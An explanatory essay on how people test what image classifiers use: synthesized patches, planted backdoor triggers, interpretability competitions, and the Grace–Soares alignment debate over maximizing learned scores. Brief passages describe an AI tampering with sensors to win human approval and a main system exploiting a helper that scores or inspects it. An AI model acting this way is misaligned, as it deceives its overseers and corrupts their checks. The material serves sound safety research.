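Retraining three emotion classifiers on the pooled answers improved their predictions by 5 to 35 percentage points. Fitting them to individuals added only another 1 to 3.5 points. Either people differ less in how they read these faces than the disagreement suggests, or about 340 answers per person are too few to learn the differences.

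## Tests of the images against what the network is known to use

A synthesized image can look recognisable and still mislead viewers about the network. Suppose a patch showing coloured circles makes a network output the label "fly". The circles may have caused this, but so may a faint pattern in the same pixels that no viewer notices. Finding out which requires evidence beyond the patch's appearance. Researchers have obtained such evidence by testing predictions of how the network will label new pictures, and by planting an association in the network so that they know what the images should reveal.

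### A traffic light on a photograph of a bee

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made patches that cause a ResNet-50 to label bees as flies. Their program adjusted activations inside BigGAN, an image generator, rather than the patch's pixels, so the patch could contain only what BigGAN can draw. It pasted the patch at random positions in many photographs, covering a sixteenth of each, and followed the gradient towards "fly" while penalizing fine noise.

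An adversarial patch made by adjusting pixels contained no coherent objects, but the patch from the generator showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. To test this, the researchers chose a traffic light, a real object with coloured circles that nobody would call a fly. The network labelled one photograph a bee with 55% confidence, then labelled it a fly with 97% confidence after they pasted in a picture of a traffic light.

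The probability of "fly" was at most 45% before the change, so its odds rose at least fortyfold. The program had not optimised the picture of the traffic light, so a hidden pattern left over from optimisation cannot explain the result.

The test doesn't show whether what mattered was the traffic light's lamps, its dark casing or the part of the bee it covered. Pasting in a traffic light with grey lamps would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers also allowed up to ten natural pictures for each such attack, and as examples they show the six photographs out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

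Patches made to turn traffic lights into flies looked different from those made to turn bees into flies. The circles are therefore evidence of what changes the network's classification from bee to fly, not of what it associates with flies in general. Starting from the source class can also be an advantage. Casper and colleagues found no evidence that ordinary pictures of African elephants, made without reference to Indian elephants, helped identify anything useful to paste in to turn an Indian elephant into an African one. The two species share most of their features, and a picture of an African elephant alone doesn't show which features differ.

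### Running the test thousands of times

A person chose the traffic light, and a person can choose well or badly. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the choice with a method called SNAFUE:

1. Make ten synthetic patches that push one class towards another.
2. Run them through the network along with 265,457 natural images, and record the activations in the second-to-last layer.
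3. Pick the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target among its ten most probable classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The researchers knew of nine successful copy-and-paste tests on ImageNet networks, including those with bees and elephants. SNAFUE found natural images that worked for all nine, and in most cases they showed features similar to the ones people had picked.

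They then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural images that SNAFUE selected, 6.9% changed the label to the target in at least half of the photographs. Pieces cut from photographs of the target class, screened in the same way, did so 10.4% of the time. The natural images were thus about two-thirds as likely to work, even though the network does not associate them with the target on their own. Some results made sense as shortcuts, such as a cat on an envelope making the network predict "carton" and a young child on a tandem making it predict "tricycle".

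SNAFUE mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic object, such as a fire engine or a street sign. The synthetic patches usually changed the label in more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did. SNAFUE may have picked poor images, or no natural object may have the same effect. Either way, a synthetic patch that reliably makes the network label a cardigan as a fire engine is weak evidence that any real object would do the same.

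### Planted associations

A copy-and-paste test can confirm a guess but can't reveal associations that nobody guessed. To check for missed associations, Casper and colleagues planted 12 in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. They did this by briefly retraining the network on ImageNet photographs, a small share of which they had altered or relabelled. The retraining lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

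| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar-skin texture → "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

They then used nine methods to synthesize images for each planted class. Each method produced 100 images, and people saw the ten with the best loss. A thousand participants, 100 for each method and 100 for all the methods together, tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

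| Method | How it makes its images | Result, averaged over the 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Optimises a small trigger and its position | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization, waves | Builds a picture from wave patterns to excite the class's output or related inner units | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization, formula | Computes each pixel's colour from its position to excite the class's output | Among the best |
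| Same, for inner units | Excites units inside the network that raise the class's logit | Worse than exciting the output |
| Adversarial patch | Adjusts the pixels of a patch | In between |
| Feature-level patch, two versions | Adjusts an image generator's activations or its weights | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Selects natural images | Among the best |
| All nine together | – | Best, but not by a statistically significant margin |

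*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that people using the best single method identified the right trigger 49% of the time. With the earlier correction for guessing, which tends to overstate recognition, that corresponds to recognising it in about 42% of cases.

The two kinds of feature visualization that raise the class's output differ mainly in how they represent the picture, yet one was among the best methods and the other among the worst. The successful kind uses the same family of formulas as the evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues. Whether a viewer finds out what the network has learned can therefore depend on how the picture is represented, which has nothing to do with the network.

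None of the nine methods let people identify the style triggers, although these controlled the network's output far more reliably than the forks and other objects did. A feature can therefore dominate the network's behaviour without being recognisable in any of the images. This is strong evidence against concluding that the network does not use a feature because people cannot see it in an image.

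Heat maps did poorly on an easier version of the task. The researchers gave 16 heat-map methods pictures that already contained a trigger patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Only one method, which covers part of the picture and checks the output, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

The benchmark may overstate what the images can show, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong. Casper and colleagues point out that real faults may be much harder to find.

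### The planted trigger and the ordinary concept

Four further triggers stayed secret for the 2024 competition, in which teams could use any method to identify them. They were all objects, and each produced its planted label between 18% and 40% of the time. Casper and colleagues report five sets of guesses:

| Method | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
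|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Some guesses were scored as wrong because they named something nobody had planted, but they may still be right about the network. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the network could have learned both associations from ordinary photographs.

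Prototype Generation is the entry closest to a full-confidence perception visualization. It adjusts pixels to excite a class, with random shifts and only a light penalty on fine detail. Tagade and Rumbelow, who made it, found that maximising only the logit tended to obscure the planted trigger with stronger features the network had learned naturally. They changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images, but the problem was still visible. An image optimised for "punching bag" may therefore show a punching bag even when the network would also give that label to a potted plant.

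Two of the other entries, FEUD and RFLA-Gen2, work around this by penalising patches that resemble the target class, so the program has to find something else that produces the label. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, the two methods that identified all four triggers, compared the altered network with a normal one. TextCAVs ranks words by how much more sensitive the altered network is to them than the normal one is, and makes no images. Such a comparison isolates what someone has added to a network, but it usually can't isolate a shortcut the network learned naturally, because there is no copy without the shortcut to compare against.

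RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists TextCAVs third of the four ranked entries, even though TextCAVs had identified every secret trigger. Over the two rounds, methods had helped people find all the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

### Coloured rectangles on traffic signs

Planted shortcuts can also test whether adversarial examples help to *remove* a shortcut. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut by pasting a small coloured rectangle into photographs of traffic signs. Each class had a fixed rectangle, so a network could learn the rectangle and ignore the sign.

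Their attack targets rules instead of labels. One rule is that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. Probes attached to the network estimate how red and how octagonal it takes the sign to be. If R, O and S are the values for red, octagonal and stop sign, each between 0 and 1, the rule can be scored as

truth = max( 1 − min(R, O), S ).

For R = 0.9, O = 0.8 and S = 0.95, the truth value is 0.95. The program follows the gradient to lower this value. For instance, reducing S to 0.1 while the probes still detect red and an octagon lowers it to 0.2. The researchers retrained each network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. They compared this with retraining on a standard attack and on a reversed attack that makes the network obey the rules better.

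The table gives the network's F1 score on unattacked pictures in the version with rectangles. F1 combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of each class's members that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | No retraining | Standard attack | Rule-breaking attack | Reversed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
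| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and colleagues conclude that attacking the rules removes the shortcut better than a standard attack does. The advantage is at most two points, and for ResNet-8 it is smaller than the variation between training runs. Nearly all the improvement came from retraining on attacked pictures of any kind, including those from the reversed attack. Retraining on broken rules also left the vision transformer weaker against the standard attack than standard retraining did, with a score of 0.676 compared with 0.885.

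The formula also shows why obeying a rule is poor evidence that a network uses it. If O is 0.02, the truth value is at least 0.98 whatever the network's answer is. A network that uses only the rectangle and never detects an octagon would therefore score almost perfectly. The researchers recognise this and don't use rule compliance to judge their networks.

### An agent that forms and tests hypotheses

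To find a shortcut that nobody planted, someone must first think of it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an agent for this job. The agent proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, has other programs generate or edit pictures to vary it, and checks the classifier's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, such as that a teddy-bear detector gives higher scores in educational settings, a separate evaluation generates new pictures with and without that attribute. If the scores for the two sets do not differ clearly, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds. In the teddy-bear example, it found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, not from classrooms in general.

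The researchers tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers with 18 kinds of known dependencies. Each classifier combined an object detector with an attribute detector, and lowered the object's score when the attribute was missing. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on beaches. The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better than those of three simpler automated methods. When another language model compared the explanations with the true dependency, it chose the agent's in 59% to 62% of cases for strong dependencies, where 50% would mean no difference.

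The agent had more trouble with classifiers that depended on two attributes. When both had to be present, it identified both in four out of five classifiers. When either was enough, it identified both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding one. Perception visualizations can miss alternatives for the same reason.

Li and colleagues also applied the agent to widely used networks. It reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a network that detects objects for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These networks have no deliberately planted dependencies to check the findings against, but their scores rose and fell with the attribute in newly generated pictures. This is better evidence than stripes in a visualization of "pedestrian" would be. It still depends on the image generator, which may change other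 things when it adds a crosswalk. The agent's assumptions also affect the results, since it did worse on dependencies that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that scores aprons higher on men.

### Whether the pictures help people predict the network

An explanation should help people predict what the network will do. Giulivi and colleagues tested whether the images their decoder reconstructs from a network's activations do this. They recruited 98 graduate students in subjects related to machine learning. The participants saw 30 photographs and guessed which of four labels the network had given each one, or answered "I just can't tell". The network had been wrong about 14 of the photographs, but participants were not told which. One group saw the reconstructions and the other saw heat maps.

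| | Heat map (58 people) | Reconstruction (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (14 photographs) | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Network right (16 photographs) | 95.9% | 75.5% |
| All 30 photographs (calculated) | 55% | 57% |

Overall the two groups did about equally well. People with heat maps seem simply to have named what they saw in the photograph, which gives the correct answer whenever the network is right. When it was wrong, they scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four labels. People with reconstructions were more willing to believe that the network had misclassified the photograph, but they also made more mistakes when it had not. This makes reconstructions more useful for finding errors, though the 35% scored when the network was wrong is only ten points above guessing. More people also seem to have abandoned the survey with reconstructions, and those who stayed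 may have been more patient. The figures can't be applied directly to perturbed images, which are made without a decoder.

More realistic images are easier to understand, but they don't necessarily show more accurately what the network uses. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the distribution of its activations in several layers matches that of real photographs of the class, instead of maximising the class's logit. This discourages repeating a feature many times, since real photographs rarely produce so many strong activations at once.

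Fifty-eight people judged the results in three ways:

- They rated how well a picture fitted a given class name. About ten times as many of VITAL's pictures as of the other methods' received one of the top two scores out of five.
- They rated how well a picture made for a unit inside the network matched the photographs that excite that unit most. VITAL again had about ten times as many high ratings as MACO, the earlier method they compared it with.
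- They described a picture in their own words without knowing the class, which is the hardest test and the least open to suggestion. On a scale of similarity in meaning, the typical description of a VITAL picture was more than 0.2 closer to the true class name than with the other methods.

CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, named the right class for 67% of the pictures VITAL made for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP named the right class for 68% of VITAL's pictures and 65% of the real photographs.

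These results show that the pictures are recognisable, but not that the network uses what is in them. The program tries to match the activation statistics of real photographs, so if most photographs of wolves contain snow, its picture of a wolf may too, whether or not snow affects the label. Görgün and colleagues address this for units inside the network by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's output. This is meant to keep grass behind an animal's ear, for example, out of the picture for a unit that detects ears. Running VITAL on a network with planted triggers would show how well the weighting works.

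### Real and synthetic cats inside the network

If a synthetic picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this for Inception-V1, using pictures made from random noise by the standard method of the *Feature Visualization* article. At each layer, they measured how similarly two pictures activate the network's units and rescaled the result:

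similarity = (synthetic vs. real, same class − real vs. real, different classes) / (real vs. real, same class − real vs. real, different classes).

A value of 1 means that the synthetic cat resembles real cats as much as they resemble one another, and a value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The value was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

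The mismatch extended beyond the earliest layers to those that supposedly respond to parts of objects. A difference in the earliest layers alone would matter little, since they respond to edges and colours, and a synthetic picture may have unusual ones. The network evidently classifies the synthetic picture and photographs as "cat" through largely different internal processing, so a viewer who recognises an ear in the synthetic picture can't assume that the same units detect ears in photographs.

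The check needs some adapting when a perception visualization starts from a photograph. A photograph of a dog, altered slightly to get the answer "cat", will probably still activate the early layers as a dog does. Comparing it layer by layer with both real dogs and real cats would show where the network stops processing it like a dog. The comparison could also show whether an image at full confidence is processed more like a real cat than one at the mid-point.

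Geirhos and colleagues also built a network in which the picture and the behaviour have nothing to do with each other. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a detector E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. Their new unit A can be written as

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0 and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but anyone who visualizes it sees a doughnut. Replacing all the output units in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A slightly altered photograph might pass the detector as natural, and then the trick would fail, although someone could train the detector on altered photographs as well.

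Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a circuit, but the researchers proved that the problem is general. Someone who knows a function's highest and lowest values, and the images that produce them, can guess the midpoint for every other image and be off by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network always exists with the same two extremes and very different values elsewhere. This is a worst-case result; networks trained on photographs may be more regular, and people did recover many planted triggers from synthesized images. Still, the proof is a reason to test each interpretation separately. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it.

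### Claims that have passed a test

The best-supported claims are narrow. Adding a traffic light to some photographs of bees makes one network classify them as flies, and the researchers got the idea from a synthesized patch. People can also use synthesized images to find a compact trigger, such as a strawberry or a fork, often enough to show that the images contain information about the network.

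By contrast, the claim that a picture shows a network's whole concept of a class has failed wherever researchers could check it. The pictures did not show the style triggers, and strong natural features hid planted ones. There is also little evidence that a network recognises a real object by the same parts that appear in a synthetic one, at least for pictures grown from noise. The centipede shapes, tiger stripes and starfish colours described earlier do come from the networks, but without an intervention on ordinary photographs, visual resemblance is the only evidence that the networks use them to recognise real centipedes, tigers and starfish.

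None of these tests compared a mid-point target with a full-confidence one. Researchers could do this by planting a trigger in a network, stopping the same program at 0.5 and at 0.99 confidence, and asking people to identify the trigger from each image.

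## The argument over the most face-like image

Full-confidence images also matter to a dispute in AI alignment, which aims to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. The dispute is over whether a network that recognises a concept well in ordinary examples can safely provide the score that another system maximises.

### Grace's faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, had imagined a machine that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom, and so might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this example removes one component of value entirely, so it is weak evidence about a system in which all the components are slightly off,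 which is the kind of error she expects from training on a lot of data.

Grace draws an analogy with faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning faces are fragile too. Yet the machine-made portraits on thispersondoesnotexist.com almost never have an obvious anatomical fault. Grace shows eight of them, unselected, and says she once saw a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values might forget boredom, but a system that learns from examples is unlikely to make such a mistake. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that language models put English adjectives in the conventional order, although nobody programmed the rule.

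The conclusion also requires that the remaining error be harmless. Grace argues that people's values differ, so a future run by an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. She makes an exception for the possibility that training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, since its real goals could be almost anything.

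### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can figure out what a face is, but said that when asked for the most face-like thing possible, they produce something that does not look much like a human face.

The argument is about how a system would use a concept to pursue a goal. The system would compare the available options and choose the one with the highest score, which is likely to be an extreme case rather than a typical one. If the image that scores highest as a face is not a face, the future that scores highest as good may not be good, even if the system scores everyday cases well.

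Grace and Soares mean different things by a learned concept. For Grace, a system has learned what a face is if the faces it typically produces are right. Soares means the inputs that a system scores highest. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the same kind of input when they maximised a logit.

### The generator and the judge

Commenters on Grace's post objected that Soares had misdescribed how face generators work. These generators turn a list of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into a portrait. The most likely list is all zeros, and one commenter posted the portrait that a network called StyleGAN2-ADA makes from it, which shows a normal face.

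That answers a different question, because the most likely output isn't necessarily the best one. Another commenter pointed out that the most likely essay according to a language model is a single word, or one word repeated over and over if the calculation corrects for length.

Other commenters took Soares to mean the network that judges faces, not the one that draws them. Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two can be:

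P(image | face) = P(face | image) · P(image) / P(face).

A generator is meant to sample from P(image | face), which is proportional to P(face | image) × P(image). A classifier estimates only P(face | image), so a program that maximises this number leaves out P(image), the probability that the image occurs at all. Suppose a classifier gives a portrait a probability of 0.98 and a patch of static 0.9999, and the portrait is a million times more likely to occur. The program would choose the static, while a generator would produce the portrait about 980,000 times as often as the static.

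Grace's own example contains a judge of a kind, because the generator is half of a GAN and learned by competing with a discriminator. One commenter predicted that the discriminator's favourite image would look very strange, but had not tried to make it. It would be an odd test in any case. For a given image, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p(real) / (p(real) + p(generated)),

where the two terms are the densities of real and generated pictures. D is highest where the generator most underproduces real photographs, perhaps for people in unusual hats. If the generator were perfect, D would be 0.5 for every face. A classifier trained to tell faces from other things is a better test of Soares's claim.

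The next objection was that nobody uses a classifier by maximising its score without limit. When a classifier steers an image generator, the generator keeps the picture realistic, and more computing power gives better pictures instead of stranger ones. One of Soares's defenders replied that people avoid unlimited maximisation because they know it produces unrealistic images, so the practice is no evidence that the classifier's scores would stay reliable under such a search.

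Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, explain why a future system might still search for options that a learned model scores highly. Face generators reproduce a distribution with plenty of examples, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to reproduce, so this kind of search is the obvious way to get it.

One commenter answered that a planner could work like an image generator, by sampling realistic plans that a judge approves of. Its failures might resemble a realistic picture of a corpse given to someone who asked for a happy person, rather than a grotesque non-face. Another commenter thought that this realism has a drawback, because it keeps the results close to what already exists. That commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to draw good faces, even with a face classifier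 to guide it. The outcome would depend heavily on the classifier, since robust classifiers can guide a search to recognisable objects without a generator.

### Small errors on average and small errors everywhere

Much of the disagreement comes down to what "slightly wrong" means. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and U′(s) the value that a system has learned. Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that the error is harmless if U and U′ never differ by more than a small amount ε. If s′ is the best outcome according to U′, and s* the best according to U, then

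U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system loses at most 0.02 by following its learned values.

The guarantee fails if the error is small only on average. Suppose a scorer is exactly right except on one input in a billion, which it wrongly scores 1, and the best real option scores 0.95. Its average error is at most a billionth, but a thorough search will choose one of the wrongly scored inputs. Jenner and Treutlein expect such errors. In their example, a system tampers with the sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching, and a judge trained on human approval gives it a high score.

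Grace's eight portraits show that faults are rare among the images a generator normally produces, but they don't rule out a judge making a large error on an image that no generator would produce.

Recognising a concept is easier than supplying a score that someone can safely maximise. A scorer's rare errors seldom matter when its inputs come from the world, but a search for the highest score selects inputs partly for those errors. Even a mild search does this to some extent. If 10 options are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring option is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 10,000 options, it is overrated by about 3.9.

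Choosing among samples is still a weaker search than following a gradient. If a generator produced a misleading image once in a trillion attempts, 10,000 samples would almost never include one. A program that adjusts the pixels directly can find such an image even if the generator almost never produces it.

### What searches have found

Ordinary networks classify some static as digits, animals or everyday objects with near-total confidence, which supports Soares's position. The experiments that showed this didn't use faces, but there is no obvious reason why a face classifier trained in the same way would be different.

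Strictly speaking, nobody has seen the most face-like image, because the programs stop at a threshold or after a set number of steps, and there are too many possible images to check that none scores higher. Some high-scoring images are recognisable, including the scenes that Fort and Whitaker made with CLIP. The safety argument requires only that a search can easily find a high-scoring input that is plainly wrong, even if another input scores higher. This is well established for ordinary networks.

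Robust networks make the prediction less certain. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. It resisted perturbations up to an L2 length of about 4, and by then they had begun to change the digits in ways that make sense to people. Deleting part of the loop of a 9 made a 7 or a 4, and deleting the middle left of an 8 made a 3. Larger robust networks have produced recognisable animals.

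Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, had disagreed in 2018 about whether this could go far enough. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary compared with the training data but are not labelled as intended. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive method that avoided them by the time people tried to build human-level AI. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites the perturbations by Gaziv and colleagues that changed people's answers as a sign that Christiano may be right.

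The trend does point that way, but in the perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues sampled, most images still looked like noise even for the most robust networks. Larger networks may also come to judge pictures more as people do. A comment below *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites a very large vision transformer with a shape bias (the tendency to go by an object's shape when its texture suggests something else) of 87%, against 96% for people. But researchers chose the pictures for that measurement, and a network can do well on those while a search still finds inputs that fool it.

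The images that most strongly activate human vision may also look strange. One commenter suspected that an image optimised for a particular person's face-detecting circuits would look monstrous, and another replied that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, do not. In monkeys, perturbed pictures have activated visual neurons more strongly than pictures of the classes those neurons normally respond to, usually without looking like those classes. People plainly have the concept of a face, so if the same is true of them, a bizarre highest-scoring image does not show that a system lacks the concept, although maximising the score would still be unsafe.

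### A threshold instead of a maximum

A designer might try to avoid the extremes by having the system accept the first option that is good enough. For images, this means stopping once the classifier's score reaches a threshold instead of maximizing it. A mid-point target goes further and is used only to find where the classifier's answer changes.

Lowering the target does not solve the problem for an ordinary network, because it only limits how far the search goes past a boundary that is itself in the wrong place. A moderate target may help more for a robust network, whose boundary usually takes a visible change to cross.

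A mid-point image therefore tests whether the classifier's label and a person's judgment change at about the same place, which neither Grace's portraits nor Soares's maximum tests. A classifier could pass this test near ordinary photographs and still give its highest score to an absurd image far from them.

### Whether a system would search for such inputs

People can judge whether an image looks like a face, so high-scoring images can show whether a particular scorer fails under a particular search. People are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan would turn out well, so a scorer of plans might have the same fault without anyone being able to see it. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, is also harder to apply to plans. It depends on a slightly altered photograph keeping its label, and, as another comment below *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, nobody has a comparable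 rule for outcomes in the world.

No image can show whether a future system would look for mistakes in how it is scored. Some alignment researchers think the danger comes specifically from designing a system to aim for a high score. They compare a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. As the children grow cleverer, only the second has a reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement. On this view, a system could use an imperfect concept of a good outcome, as people do, without searching for the inputs that distort it most. Researchers also disagree about whether training can reliably produce such a system, and experiments on image classifiers have little bearing on that question.

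*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when a main AI system is likely to exploit a helper, such as a second network that scores its work. Exploitation is more likely if the main system's training directly rewards high scores from the helper, or if the main system understands its own situation well enough to see an advantage in exploiting it. The risk is lower if the main system's training has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the main system for hidden goals. The risk also depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit. Denying the main system access to the helper's gradients would make the search harder but might not be enough, since the evolutionary program of Nguyen and colleagues fooled networks without using gradients.
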